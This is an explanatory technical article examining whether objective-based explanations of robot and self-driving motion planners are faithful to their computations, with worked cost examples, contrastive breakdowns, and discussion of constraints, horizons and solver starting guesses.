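# Are explanations of a motion planner by its objectives faithful to what the planner computes?

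## What planners compute and what a faithful explanation is

A motion planner is the program that works out where a self-driving car or a mobile robot goes next. It takes in a description of the surroundings and outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Engineers define a good trajectory by writing down objectives, such as staying away from obstacles, keeping up a reasonable speed, and limiting the sideways force on passengers in bends. Explanations of the planner's behavior use the same objectives. For example, a passenger who asks why the car slowed might be told that it slowed to keep clear of a cyclist. That answer may describe what happened inside the program, or it may only fit the result, and the passenger can't tell which.

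Such planners have driven on real roads for years. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) describes one that ran in dozens of cars on Apollo, the open-source driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. By May 2018, it had driven autonomously for 3,380 hours and about 68,000 kilometres. Its developers name safety and comfort among their design aims.

### From sensors to steering

Most driving systems are chains of separate programs. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes five stages. Sensing gathers raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Perception identifies objects and lanes in that data, and prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning comes next, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes to follow the plan. The planner also needs localization, which tracks where the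 car is.

So the planner works only from a record of the cyclist. Kapse notes that object detectors typically output a bounding box and a class label and omit the rest of the scene. If perception has labelled a signpost as a cyclist, the planner will keep its distance from the signpost, and the explanation "it kept clear of a cyclist" will describe the planning correctly even though the object was a signpost.

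*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, yield or change lanes) and trajectory planning (the exact path and timing over the next moments). Objectives such as clearance belong mostly to trajectory planning. But the decision to stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking may already have been made in behaviour planning, where, according to the review, working systems widely use fixed rules to simplify the later calculation. An explanation that mentions only objectives would omit those rules.

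*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner's inputs and outputs in nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners in simulation on scenes from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. The planner receives the observed objects and the predicted paths of other road users, and returns a sequence of poses (positions with headings) at set times in the future. A controller then tracks the sequence using a simple model of how a car moves, because the planner's poses may not be physically drivable.

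The car's motion can therefore differ from the motion the planner chose. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving benchmarks, reports that after further training, the average peak acceleration planned by ReCogDrive-2B, a learned planner, rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak acceleration along its direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Planners traditionally look for the lowest-cost trajectory among those the car can drive without hitting anything. The cost is a single number that combines the objectives. For example, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes FrenetiX, an open-source planner that generates candidate trajectories, discards the unsafe and physically impossible ones, picks the remaining candidate with the lowest user-defined cost, and repeats this as the car moves. Predictions also affect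 which trajectories a planner discards. In *Closing the Loop* (2025), the planner's collision limits depend on the predicted paths of other road users.

Some systems have no separate planner. An end-to-end system replaces the whole chain with one neural network that runs from sensors to controls. An early example is ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered from camera and laser images. Kapse raises the usual complaint that when such a system makes a bad decision, it is hard to find the source of the error.

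### Clearance, speed and lateral acceleration

Clearance is how close, in metres, the car would come to an obstacle or to ground it must not drive on. Because obstacles move, the planner computes clearance from the cyclist's predicted position, which may differ from where she ends up.

Speed is in metres per second (10 m/s is 36 km/h). A racing planner is designed to maximize speed. On ordinary roads, the objective is more often a target speed, with a penalty for deviating from it.

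Lateral acceleration measures how hard passengers feel pushed sideways. In a bend, it equals the speed squared divided by the radius. A car taking a bend with a 25-metre radius at 10 m/s produces 100/25 = 4 m/s², about four tenths of gravity. *Impact analysis of cooperative perception on the performance of automated driving*, a simulation study of roundabouts, cites earlier work that links comfortable driving with accelerations below 2 m/s². To stay below that in the same bend, the car would have to slow to about 7 m/s.

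These quantities depend on one another. In the planner of *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025), the target speed depends partly on a lateral acceleration limit of 4 m/s². A tight bend lowers the target, and the speed objective then slows the car even when nobody else is on the road.

Planners usually have more than three objectives. *PlannerForge* (2026), which describes a tool for testing planners, lists thirteen separately weighted terms for the planner FrenetiX, including jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), path length and offset from the lane centre. The planner in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has cost terms for length, smoothness, obstacle clearance and traffic rules. An explanation that cites only clearance, speed and lateral acceleration may therefore leave out the term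 that decided the choice.

### Do objectives explain the planner?

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainability in Modular Autonomous Vehicle Software*, write that planning algorithms provide explainability through "human-designed objectives". Their examples are the three above: maximize the distance to obstacles and undrivable areas, maximize velocity, and minimize lateral acceleration. This is a position paper, and it offers no experiment to support this claim. Their own racing planner, which moves between aggressiveness and restraint, takes a different approach to explainability. The general view is still current in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), which describes cost-based planners as an interpretable interface between perception and action.

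Explaining a motion planner by its objectives is clearly right in one respect, because a program that minimizes a cost built from objectives does use them. People chose those objectives, and they have names and units. It is less clear whether they explain the trajectory the program produced or how the program came to choose it.

Zheng and colleagues take their criteria for explanations, interpretability and completeness, from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). An explanation is interpretable if people can understand it, which requires a simple enough description in words that mean something to the user. Completeness means that it describes the system's operation accurately, and a more complete explanation lets someone anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. For a planner, the perfectly complete explanation would be the full program with every weight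 and every input, which is no use to a passenger. "It puts safety first" is easy to understand but predicts almost nothing. Gilpin and colleagues accept that explanations must trade off interpretability against completeness, but they call it fundamentally unethical to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand.

Zheng and colleagues start from this definition but later depart from it. When they compare controllers that keep a car within safe limits, they treat matching a standard method's performance as a sign of high completeness. But completeness in the original definition is a property of the explanation, not the controller, and a planner can drive very well even if every explanation of it is wrong.

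### Faithful and plausible

In their paper on language software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's decision, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. If engineers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will sound right but may have no connection with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

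They also describe an imaginary system that shows why user studies can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. The system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because the sensible-looking ones appear only with correct answers. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

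The same problem could arise in a car. *Cars that Explain*, an Agents Lab essay on explainable vehicles, describes a car that stops abruptly and then shows its passenger a recording of a child chasing a ball. A passenger would accept this explanation even if the car had braked for a plastic bag and the child had just happened to be in the picture. The essay requires explanations to be faithful to the process they explain, but the recording alone can't show that the car braked for the child.

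Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. This seems too pessimistic for many motion planners. If a planner scores candidates, an engineer can look up the numbers, change them and run the planner again. Their warning that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify applies better to planners, because the same is true of the claim that a planner is explainable because its objectives have names. They also want faithfulness to be a matter of degree, so that an explanation method may be good enough for some inputs and not for others. This suits planners, since an explanation by objectives might be faithful on an open road but not in the half-second when a safety check takes over.

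### What "the car slowed to keep clear of the cyclist" can mean

Someone who says this sentence may be making any of three claims. The score claim is that the chosen trajectory does well on the named objective, which here means that the car passed the cyclist with plenty of room. The difference claim is that the planner would have chosen a different trajectory without the clearance objective. The process claim is that the algorithm chose the trajectory by weighing clearance against the other objectives.

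Suppose the car is approaching a bend with a 25-metre radius at 14 m/s. Its planner has the 4 m/s² limit on lateral acceleration, so the target speed in the bend is 10 m/s. A cyclist is riding through the bend. The car slows to 10 m/s and passes two metres from her, so the score claim is true. If the clearance objective is deleted and the planner runs again, the car still slows to 10 m/s because of the bend and follows the same line, so the difference claim is false.

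In a second case, the cyclist is on a straight road and oncoming traffic leaves the car no room to swing out. This car's engineers wrote the aim of keeping clear of cyclists into the planner as a hard constraint rather than a cost term. The planner discards any trajectory that comes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. Every candidate at full speed fails, so the car slows down. Without the constraint it would have kept its speed, so the difference claim is true. The process claim is false, because the planner did not weigh clearance against speed. It would have slowed by any amount to increase the clearance from 1.49 metres to 1.5, but not at all to increase it from 1.5 to 1.6.

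The two accounts predict different behaviour. In *PlannerForge*, FrenetiX has a "Sporty" preset that raises the weight on speed and lowers the weight on predicted obstacles. Such a setting should make a planner that weighs clearance against speed pass cyclists more closely, but it can't make a planner with a fixed 1.5-metre rule pass closer than that.

The claims also can't be ranked so that each one implies those below it. In the bend, the planner may well have computed a clearance cost for every candidate and added it to the total without changing which candidate won. The process claim would then be true and the difference claim false. On a very narrow road, clearance may make the difference by leading a car to pass at 80 centimetres instead of 50, even though its clearance score is still poor.

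Only the difference claim and the process claim are about what produced the decision, so only they can make the explanation faithful. The score claim would be just as true if the same trajectory had been chosen at random. Driving benchmarks, which score trajectories from outside the planner, show how little a good score can mean. In Bench2Drive, the comfort score checks several quantities, including maximum lateral acceleration, against limits derived from human driving. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car that barely moves passes all of these checks trivially, and cites an analysis of eight models in which the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. *When the Score Becomes the Target* found that in another benchmark, the lateral acceleration check, one of six for comfort, always gives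 the same result because the motion model sets lateral acceleration to zero.

People who ask why a planner did something often want the difference claim. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner decided on it, and they observe that "why did you do that?" frequently means "why didn't you do what I would have done?" They write about planners that choose sequences of actions, such as a rover's, but the point also applies to motion planners. A useful reply shows what is wrong with the alternative, or at least that it is no better. The questioner generally doesn't want a list of the algorithm's steps.

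Some people do need the steps, though. A safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to take over, mainly has to anticipate what the car will do. If she believes that it slows for cyclists when it actually slows for bends, she will wrongly trust it to slow for a cyclist on a straight road. An engineer with the same false belief may raise the weight on clearance and find that the car drives as before. Zheng and colleagues give assigning blame after the fact as a reason to want interpretable actions. For that, a crash investigator needs more than a measured distance to the cyclist. She has to find out whether a weight, a fixed rule or a wrong label from perception produced the decision, since different people may be responsible for each. The University of York's *interpretability techniques*, which is guidance on safety assurance, treats whether explanations suit their audience and whether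 they are faithful to the system process as separate questions.

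## Planners that choose by a weighted sum of objectives

The easiest planner for a crash investigator to examine would be one that lists candidate trajectories, computes a weighted sum of objectives for each, and drives the one with the lowest sum, because she could print out a table of everything that decided the choice. Learned planners have not overtaken this older kind everywhere. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from textbook methods and compared them with learned ones. On one nuPlan test set, a textbook planner that samples candidates and picks the one with the lowest sum scored 90.0, while the published score of Diffusion Planner, a neural network, is 89.9. With simulated traffic that reacts to the car, the scores were 90.4 and 82.8. Both planners knew exactly where the other road users were, so these scores are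 a poor guide to driving with real sensors.

### From candidates to a choice

The planner first generates candidate trajectories. *RACP* (2024), which describes a planner for traffic whose next move is uncertain, does this in a common way. Its planner measures position along the lane and sideways from it, picks a range of possible end states, and joins the car's present state to each with a smooth polynomial curve.

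It then removes every candidate that breaks a hard constraint. To check for collisions, the planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares the car's position with each obstacle's predicted position at the same time, starting at 0.1 seconds and continuing along the trajectory, and discards any candidate that overlaps with an obstacle.

For each remaining candidate, the planner computes the cost terms, each of which reduces several seconds of driving to one number. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) sums the squared difference between the car's speed and the desired speed over the whole trajectory, but scores progress only by comparing where the trajectory starts with where it ends.

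The terms come in different units, so many planners normalize them, which means dividing each one by a typical or maximum value. The planner then multiplies each term by a weight and adds the results:

J(T) = w₁f₁(T) + w₂f₂(T) + … = Σ wᵢfᵢ(T)

Here T is a trajectory, fᵢ(T) is its normalized cost on objective i, and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The planner drives the trajectory with the lowest J.

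Some planners rank their candidates by cost before checking them. The racing planner in *SGTP* (2026), for example, goes through its ranked candidates and takes the lowest-cost one that stays on the track and keeps far enough from the other cars. Both orders select the same trajectory if the checks are the same. But a planner that ranks first also has a cost for the trajectories it rejected, which can matter when somebody asks about one of them.

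### Three ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car is coming up behind a cyclist and three candidate trajectories satisfy the hard constraints. For each candidate, d is the smallest distance to the cyclist, v is the average speed and a is the highest lateral acceleration. The clearance cost is max(0, 2 − d)/2, which is zero when d is at least two metres. The speed cost is (10 − v)/10 and the lateral cost is a/4. The weights on the clearance, speed and lateral costs are 4, 2 and 1.

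| Candidate | d (m) | v (m/s) | a (m/s²) | 4 × clearance cost | 2 × speed cost | 1 × lateral cost | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 9 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| C | 1.8 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.55 |

Candidate B drives past at full speed, leaving little room. A swings out quite sharply and hardly slows. C slows to 5.5 m/s and leaves the most room, and the planner chooses it because its total, 1.55, is the lowest.

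To answer a passenger who expected a different trajectory, we can subtract one total from the other. For any two candidates A and B,

J(B) − J(A) = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ(B) − fᵢ(A))

so each objective has its own share of the difference. In the next table, a positive number means that the objective favours C.

| C compared with | Clearance | Speed | Lateral acceleration | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
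| B | +2.00 | −0.90 | −0.05 | +1.05 |
| A | +0.60 | −0.70 | +0.25 | +0.15 |

The planner prefers C to B because of clearance. C is worse on the other two objectives, but its extra metre of clearance counts for twice as much as those two disadvantages together. "The car slowed to keep clear of the cyclist" is a good answer to someone who expected the car to drive straight on.

It is a worse answer to someone who expected A, because compared with A, C loses more on speed (0.70) than it gains on clearance (0.60). The planner chooses C only because C also has lower lateral acceleration, which is worth another 0.25. So the same decision needs two different explanations, both correct, depending on which alternative the person expected.

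This breakdown is exact because each objective's share depends only on its own two values and a fixed weight, and the shares add up to the whole difference between the totals. The planner ranked these candidates by their totals alone, so the subtraction rearranges the planner's own arithmetic and doesn't need a second model that imitates the planner. If a neural network computes the terms, the sum is still exact, but someone has to check that each term measures what its name suggests. The breakdown doesn't show what the planner would have done without the clearance term, because deleting a term changes the totals of all the candidates.

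The explanation is exact because the planner adds the weighted terms. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, study planners that instead take the largest weighted term as the cost of a trajectory, plus a tiny correction to break ties. Under that rule, A costs 1.00 and B costs 2.40, both because of clearance, and C costs 0.90 because of speed. C still wins, by 0.10 over A. But that 0.10 is the gap between A's clearance cost and C's speed cost, so we can't divide it among the objectives. A faithful explanation would be that A's largest weighted term is slightly larger than C's.

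### How much of the breakdown to report

An explanation can give three numbers in one sentence, but FrenetiX, the open-source planner from the previous section, has thirteen weighted terms, so someone has to decide which ones to mention.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a collision avoidance planner for ships in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* An officer supervises the ship and has to approve each manoeuvre or take over. The planner adds up seven costs, including collision risk, compliance with the traffic rules at sea, and deviation from the planned course. The explanation compares the proposed manoeuvre with the original route and with one alternative. For each comparison, it mentions only the objective whose cost the proposed manoeuvre reduces the most. It also translates that cost into something the officer can picture, which for collision risk is how close the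 two ships would come to each other.

With the cyclist, this rule would pick out clearance in both comparisons, which works well against B but badly against A. Against A, the passenger would hear that the car passes at 1.8 metres instead of 1.5. This is true, and clearance is C's largest advantage, but she would wrongly conclude that the extra 30 centimetres outweigh slowing down by 3.5 m/s. The extra clearance lowers the planner's cost by 0.60, while the lost speed raises it by 0.70.

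*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, gives a better rule. It was designed for programs that learn by trial and error and predict several kinds of reward for each action, but the arithmetic also applies here. The rule adds up the chosen option's disadvantages relative to an alternative, then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. Against B, the disadvantages total 0.95, and clearance (2.00) is enough to outweigh them. The disadvantages against A total 0.70, which is more than the advantage in clearance, so the explanation must also include lateral acceleration, bringing the total advantage to 0.85. The method also reports the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary, in this case the loss of speed. The passenger would hear that the wider gap and the gentler turn together outweighed the slower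 pass.

Jose and colleagues showed their explanations to four experienced mariners, who mostly found them useful for understanding the system, although the extra reading added to their workload. In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four declined the proposed manoeuvre and wanted instead to talk to the other ships and agree on a different one. The planner's cost has no term for negotiating with other ships, so an explanation that compares costs could not have addressed their objection.

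### Explaining trade-offs to users

A much larger study, *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), uses an indoor delivery robot meant to arrive quickly, avoid collisions, and stay out of private areas. The study models the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which actions have uncertain results and the planner picks an action for every situation that might arise. Each objective is therefore measured by an expected value, such as 0.8 collisions on a trip. The planner normalizes these values and minimizes their weighted sum.

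After the planner has found its route, the method looks for alternatives by planning again for each objective, with the requirement that this objective improve by a certain amount. Each alternative must be Pareto-optimal, which means that no other route improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Otherwise, the planner's choice could look good only because it was compared with a poor alternative. The required improvement also can't be too small, because users learn nothing about the trade-off from two nearly identical routes. If no route improves on an objective, the explanation is that the objective is already at its best possible value.

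The text follows a template that lists what the robot would gain and lose by choosing the alternative, then states that the gain isn't worth the loss. For example, the robot rejects a route that is five minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. Users see the tradeoff between minutes and collisions that the weights imply, but not the weights themselves.

The template has the robot say that it "decided not to do that", but the method doesn't show that the planner considered the alternative and rejected it. The method computes the alternatives separately, and the planner may never have evaluated them individually. The comparison of costs is still correct, because the best plan costs no more than any other plan the robot could have followed.

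Sukkerd and colleagues tested the explanations on paid workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant received a list of prices for the three objectives, such as $1 per second of travel, and then saw three building maps, each with a route the robot proposed. For each map, they judged whether the route was the best available at those prices and said how sure they were. In half of the scenarios it was not the best, because the robot had planned with different priorities. The control group saw each route with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other group also saw one to three alternatives with the explanations. Of the 106 recruits, 7 gave invalid answers, which left 49 people in the control group, 50 in the other, and 297 judgements.

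The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with explanations (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12). The paper's discussion misstates this as users being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probabilities. Its regression coefficients imply that when the robot's priorities matched the price list, a typical participant was right about 68% of the time without explanations and 89% with them. When they didn't match, the figures were about 44% and 75%. Without explanations, people were slightly worse than chance at recognizing a mismatch, but felt just as confident as when the priorities matched. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

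This is good evidence that people can use such explanations, but some of the improvement may come from the alternatives alone. Participants had the prices and were allowed a calculator, so they could work out that another route was cheaper without reading why the robot had rejected it. The study also didn't include any unfaithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would notice one. The reason to trust these explanations is the method, which takes its numbers from the planner's own cost function.

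### Where an exact breakdown still misleads

The words attached to the arithmetic can mislead even when the arithmetic is exact. "Clearance" is the best example. Suppose a trajectory with ten time steps passes a cyclist at 1 metre in one step and is 10 metres away in the other nine, while a second trajectory stays 2 metres away in all ten. Most people would say the second keeps clearer of the cyclist, because they think of the closest moment.

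The planner in *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving and Racing* (2022), however, gives the first trajectory the lower obstacle cost. It sums the inverse distances (1 divided by the distance) over the time steps, which gives 1/1 + 9 × 1/10 = 1.9 for the first trajectory and 10 × 1/2 = 5 for the second. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* (2024) uses an average of inverse distances, which gives the same ranking. A planner that counts only the worst moment would give the second trajectory the lower cost. *Functional Gradient Motion Planning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2016) tries both a maximum and an approximate total. With a sum over time, slowing down next to a cyclist can even raise the clearance cost, because the car spends more time steps near the cyclist.

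In the example with three candidates, the clearance cost is zero at two metres or more. If the car had passed at 2.5 metres instead of 2.1, "it moved over to give her more room" would be a false explanation of the decision, because the clearance cost is zero at both distances.

Weights are just as easy to misread. In the example, clearance has a weight of 4 and speed has a weight of 2. Telling a passenger that clearance matters twice as much as speed would be misleading, because the ratio of the weights depends on how the objectives are normalized. An engineer could divide the clearance term by 4 instead of 2 and double its weight to 8, and the planner would make exactly the same decisions. A more useful explanation gives the trade-off between the objectives: below two metres, 10 centimetres of clearance count as much as 1 m/s of speed, whichever way the engineer writes the formula.

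Real cost functions can make this even harder to see. In *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving*, two weights multiply the lateral acceleration term, one for acceleration and one for the whole group of lateral terms. The acceleration weight also applies to acceleration along the road, so raising it to make the car take bends more gently would also change how the car brakes.

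The weights may not express anybody's values either. Look set the weights and clearance margins for nuPlan by random search, keeping those that scored best on 84 training scenarios. *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization* calls its weights "highly sensitive and hand-tuned". If a company explained such a planner by saying that its engineers had decided how much speed to give up for safety, it would be making that up.

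Engineers also can't reach every compromise by changing the weights. Suppose three candidates have clearance and speed costs of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third is a sensible compromise, and neither of the others is better on both objectives, yet no weighted sum selects it. With both weights at 1, its weighted sum is 1.2, while the others have sums of 1. If the weights are unequal but still add up to 2, its sum stays at 1.2 and one of the others falls below 1. Wilde and colleagues show the same thing for a robot that has to pass two obstacles and balance the length of its path against its distance from them. An explanation that attributes the choice of an extreme to the weights is correct, but it wrongly suggests that other weights would have produced the compromise.

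A hard constraint can also remove the trajectory that the passenger is asking about. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, crosses a solid centre line and passes the cyclist at 10 m/s with 1.9 metres of room and a lateral acceleration of 1.2 m/s². Its cost would be 0.20 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.50, far below C's 1.55. If the passenger asks why the car didn't go around like that, the objectives can't explain it, because they favour D. The car didn't take D because the planner has a rule against crossing solid lines. Jose and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the alternative is always one of the trajectories the planner searched, so that the chosen one can't cost more. But people will ask about trajectories outside that set. A planner that ranks trajectories before it checks them, like the one in *SGTP*, would at least have D at the top of its list, marked as failing the check.

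A cost term with a large enough weight can act almost like a rule. In *Utilizing Priors in Sampling-based Cost Minimization*, collision is one of the cost terms, but its weight is so large that any contact with an obstacle adds a large cost. The planner does weigh collisions against smoothness, since it adds both costs together, but in practice a smoother ride will hardly ever make up for a collision.

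The last problem is an explanation that cites a quantity the cost function doesn't contain. Chen, Wang and Pei (2026), in *Track A*, describe a planner for a drone that films a walking person. It works offline, which means that it computes the whole flight in advance. Its cost is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 1.0 | distance flown in each step |
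| Viewpoint | 2.0 | deviation from the desired camera position |
| Visibility | 18.0 | share of the sight lines to the person that something blocks |
| Safety | 8.0 | squared penalty for being within 5 metres of an obstacle |
| Smoothness | 0.15 | change in altitude |

The objectives include a safety term, but it penalizes low clearance only below five metres. The weighted penalty is 8 × (2/5)² = 1.28 at 3 metres and 3.92 at 1.5 metres, where a hard constraint takes effect. Losing one of the five sight lines adds 18/5 = 3.6 to the weighted sum. In tests on 248 scenarios, the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight averaged 4.99 metres. On any flight that stayed at least five metres from obstacles, the safety term was zero throughout, and obstacles could have influenced the route only by blocking the view or ruling out positions.

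The weighted sum has no term for acceleration or jerk, and its "smoothness" term covers only climbing and descending, which most people wouldn't expect from the name. Because the planner never computed acceleration, avoiding hard acceleration can't be why it chose a gentle turn. Someone watching the drone might still explain the turn that way, and the turn could well score highly on that measure.

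In the same tests, the planner did little to limit acceleration. Its peak acceleration averaged 22.6 m/s², more than twice gravity. A right-angle turn at 8 m/s produces this acceleration when the velocity changes within a single half-second step (8 × √2 / 0.5 ≈ 22.6). Chen and colleagues attribute the peaks to the coarse grid on which the drone moves, and they expect a smoothing step, which they had switched off for these measurements, to reduce them. If it does, none of the five objectives will explain the lower acceleration, because it will come from the smoothing step.

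## What the search, the solver and the safety checks decide

The drone planner's smoothing step shapes a trajectory without being an objective, and so do several other parts of a planner. A planner has to find some trajectories before it can compare their costs. It also has to stop searching at some point, and another program may change the trajectory it chose before the car moves. Someone who knows every term and weight in the cost function can therefore still give the wrong reason for a decision.

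### The reasons experts give

People who work with these planners know this. For *How experts explain motion planner output* (2021), Brandão, Canal and colleagues sent a questionnaire to motion planning experts. Of the 31 respondents, 29 had more than a year's experience and took the whole survey. These 29 had a median of four years' experience, and only one worked in industry. In some questions, the experts saw two paths for a simulated household robot and had to explain how the planner could have returned path A when path B was optimal. They mentioned the weights, the solver's starting guess, too few samples, and chance.

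Brandão and colleagues sorted the explanations they collected from the whole survey into four types:

| Type of explanation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How the planner works | 13 | time limit, starting guess, too few samples, chance, a software bug |
| The problem it had to solve | 17 | blocked space, conflicting constraints, path A costs less |
| Something to show in a picture | 6 | where the expected path becomes impossible |
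| Unknown | 1 | "I don't know" |

Only four of these 37 explanations refer to the objectives, their weights, or how well a path scores or how safe it is. Each explanation is counted once, however many people gave it, so the numbers can't show how often objectives are the right answer. The questions about A and B also assumed that the planner had missed the best path.

Brandão and colleagues got most of the experts' answers about how the planner works when they asked for typical reasons for failures and odd motions. When they asked which explanations would be useful to get from a planner, many answers were about the problem instead, such as a cluttered room or an object out of reach. Designers who build explanations around what people find useful may therefore leave out the search even when it determined the outcome.

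### Samples, time limits and horizons

In the earlier example of a car coming up behind a cyclist, candidate C slowed down and had a total cost of 1.55, while candidate A swung out at nearly full speed and had a total cost of 1.70. If the planner picks its candidates at random and happens not to generate C, it will drive A. The correct answer to a passenger who asks why the car didn't slow down is then that the planner never considered C. The objectives can't provide that answer, because C has the lower total cost.

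A fixed grid of candidates makes the result repeatable, but it leaves out the paths between them. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* describes a planner that first searches a grid of points ahead of the car. Its developers write that this search "in almost all cases would not" find the optimal path. For example, the chosen path might pass an obstacle on the correct side but at the wrong distance. If the planner stopped there, the exact clearance might reflect only the spacing of the grid.

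Time limits have a similar effect. *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for a robot that moves among pedestrians. The planner looks for different routes around them, stopping after 30 random samples or 10 milliseconds, and then refines up to four routes in parallel. When the 50-millisecond planning cycle ends, it stops any unfinished refinements and chooses among the finished ones. On a slower computer, the same cost function could therefore lead to a different route. An investigator would need to know which refinements had finished as well as their values under the cost function.

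A planner also adds up costs only as far ahead as it plans, a limit called its horizon. The horizon is 6 seconds for de Groot and colleagues' robot, and *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* gives at least 8 seconds or 200 metres.

Suppose a car is following a cyclist at 5 m/s on a road where its target speed is 10 m/s. The planner's objective assigns a penalty of 0.5 per second for driving this far below the target. Overtaking would add a total penalty of 4 for lateral acceleration and smaller clearance. Over six seconds, the penalty for staying behind is 3, so a planner with a six-second horizon stays behind. With a ten-second horizon, that penalty would be 5 and the planner would overtake.

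The six-second planner makes the same comparison every time it replans, so it could follow the cyclist for a minute, at a total cost of 30, to avoid a cost of 4. "Overtaking wasn't worth it" is true of the sum the planner computed, but most passengers would think it referred to the whole trip, so a faithful explanation has to add "in the next six seconds".

### The solver's starting guess

Many planners start with a single trajectory, called the starting guess, rather than choosing from a list. A solver repeatedly makes small changes that lower the trajectory's cost, until no small change lowers it further. The result is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby trajectory has a lower cost, but a very different one might.

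For a simple case, let y be the car's sideways offset from its preferred line in metres, with positive numbers to the left. A box lies 0.2 metres to the left of the line. The cost is

J(y) = y² + 4·exp(−(y − 0.2)²)

The first term penalizes leaving the line. The second is largest at the box and falls away on both sides. The slope of the cost is

J′(y) = 2y − 8(y − 0.2)·exp(−(y − 0.2)²)

which is zero at three offsets:

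| Offset y | Position | Cost of leaving the line | Cost of the box | Total J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.05 | right of the box | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1.94 |
| 0.27 | almost at the box | 0.07 | 3.98 | 4.05 |
| 1.30 | left of the box | 1.69 | 1.19 | 2.88 |

The first and last rows are local minima, and the middle row is the local maximum between them. Suppose the solver starts at y = 0.5. The slope there is −1.19, so the cost falls as y increases, and the solver moves left. If each step is a tenth of the slope, the offset goes from 0.5 to 0.62, then to 0.78, and eventually settles near 1.30. The car passes on the left at a cost of 2.88, although it could have passed on the right at a cost of 1.94.

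The explanation "this side scored better" is then false. Citing only one objective doesn't make it true, because the left side is worse on both: it takes the car farther from its line and closer to the box.

It is still true that the car moved over because of the box, since the solver returns to y = 0 if we delete the second term and start again from 0.5. The solver also used both terms at every step, but it compared only neighbouring offsets and never compared left with right. The car went left because the starting guess was to the left of the hilltop at 0.27.

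A planner can also end up on the better side for this reason. From y = 0, the solver moves right and finishes at −1.05, and now "this side scored better" is true. But if we move the preferred line half a metre to the left, the first term becomes (y − 0.5)², and the cost is 3.15 on the right and 1.74 on the left. The solver still goes right from y = 0, so the lower cost wasn't why it went right before the change.

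Starting guesses often come from the recent past. In the tests by de Groot and colleagues, the ordinary planner they used for comparison started from its previous plan, shifted forward in time. A car with such a planner might pass the box on the left because it had just moved half a metre left to avoid a pothole. An explanation given after the car has passed the pothole would mention only the box.

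*Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) calls strong dependence on the starting guess a major limitation of both main families of trajectory solvers. The starting guess can even prevent a solver from finding any usable trajectory. In an example from *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026), the starting guess is a straight line that runs into a U-shaped obstacle, and a standard solver gets stuck there and fails even though a way around exists.

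However, the starting guess doesn't always determine which side of an obstacle the robot passes on. De Groot and colleagues show an example with two starting guesses, one on each side of the obstacle. The solver returns two different trajectories when the weight on following the reference path is low, but the same trajectory from both guesses when the weight is high.

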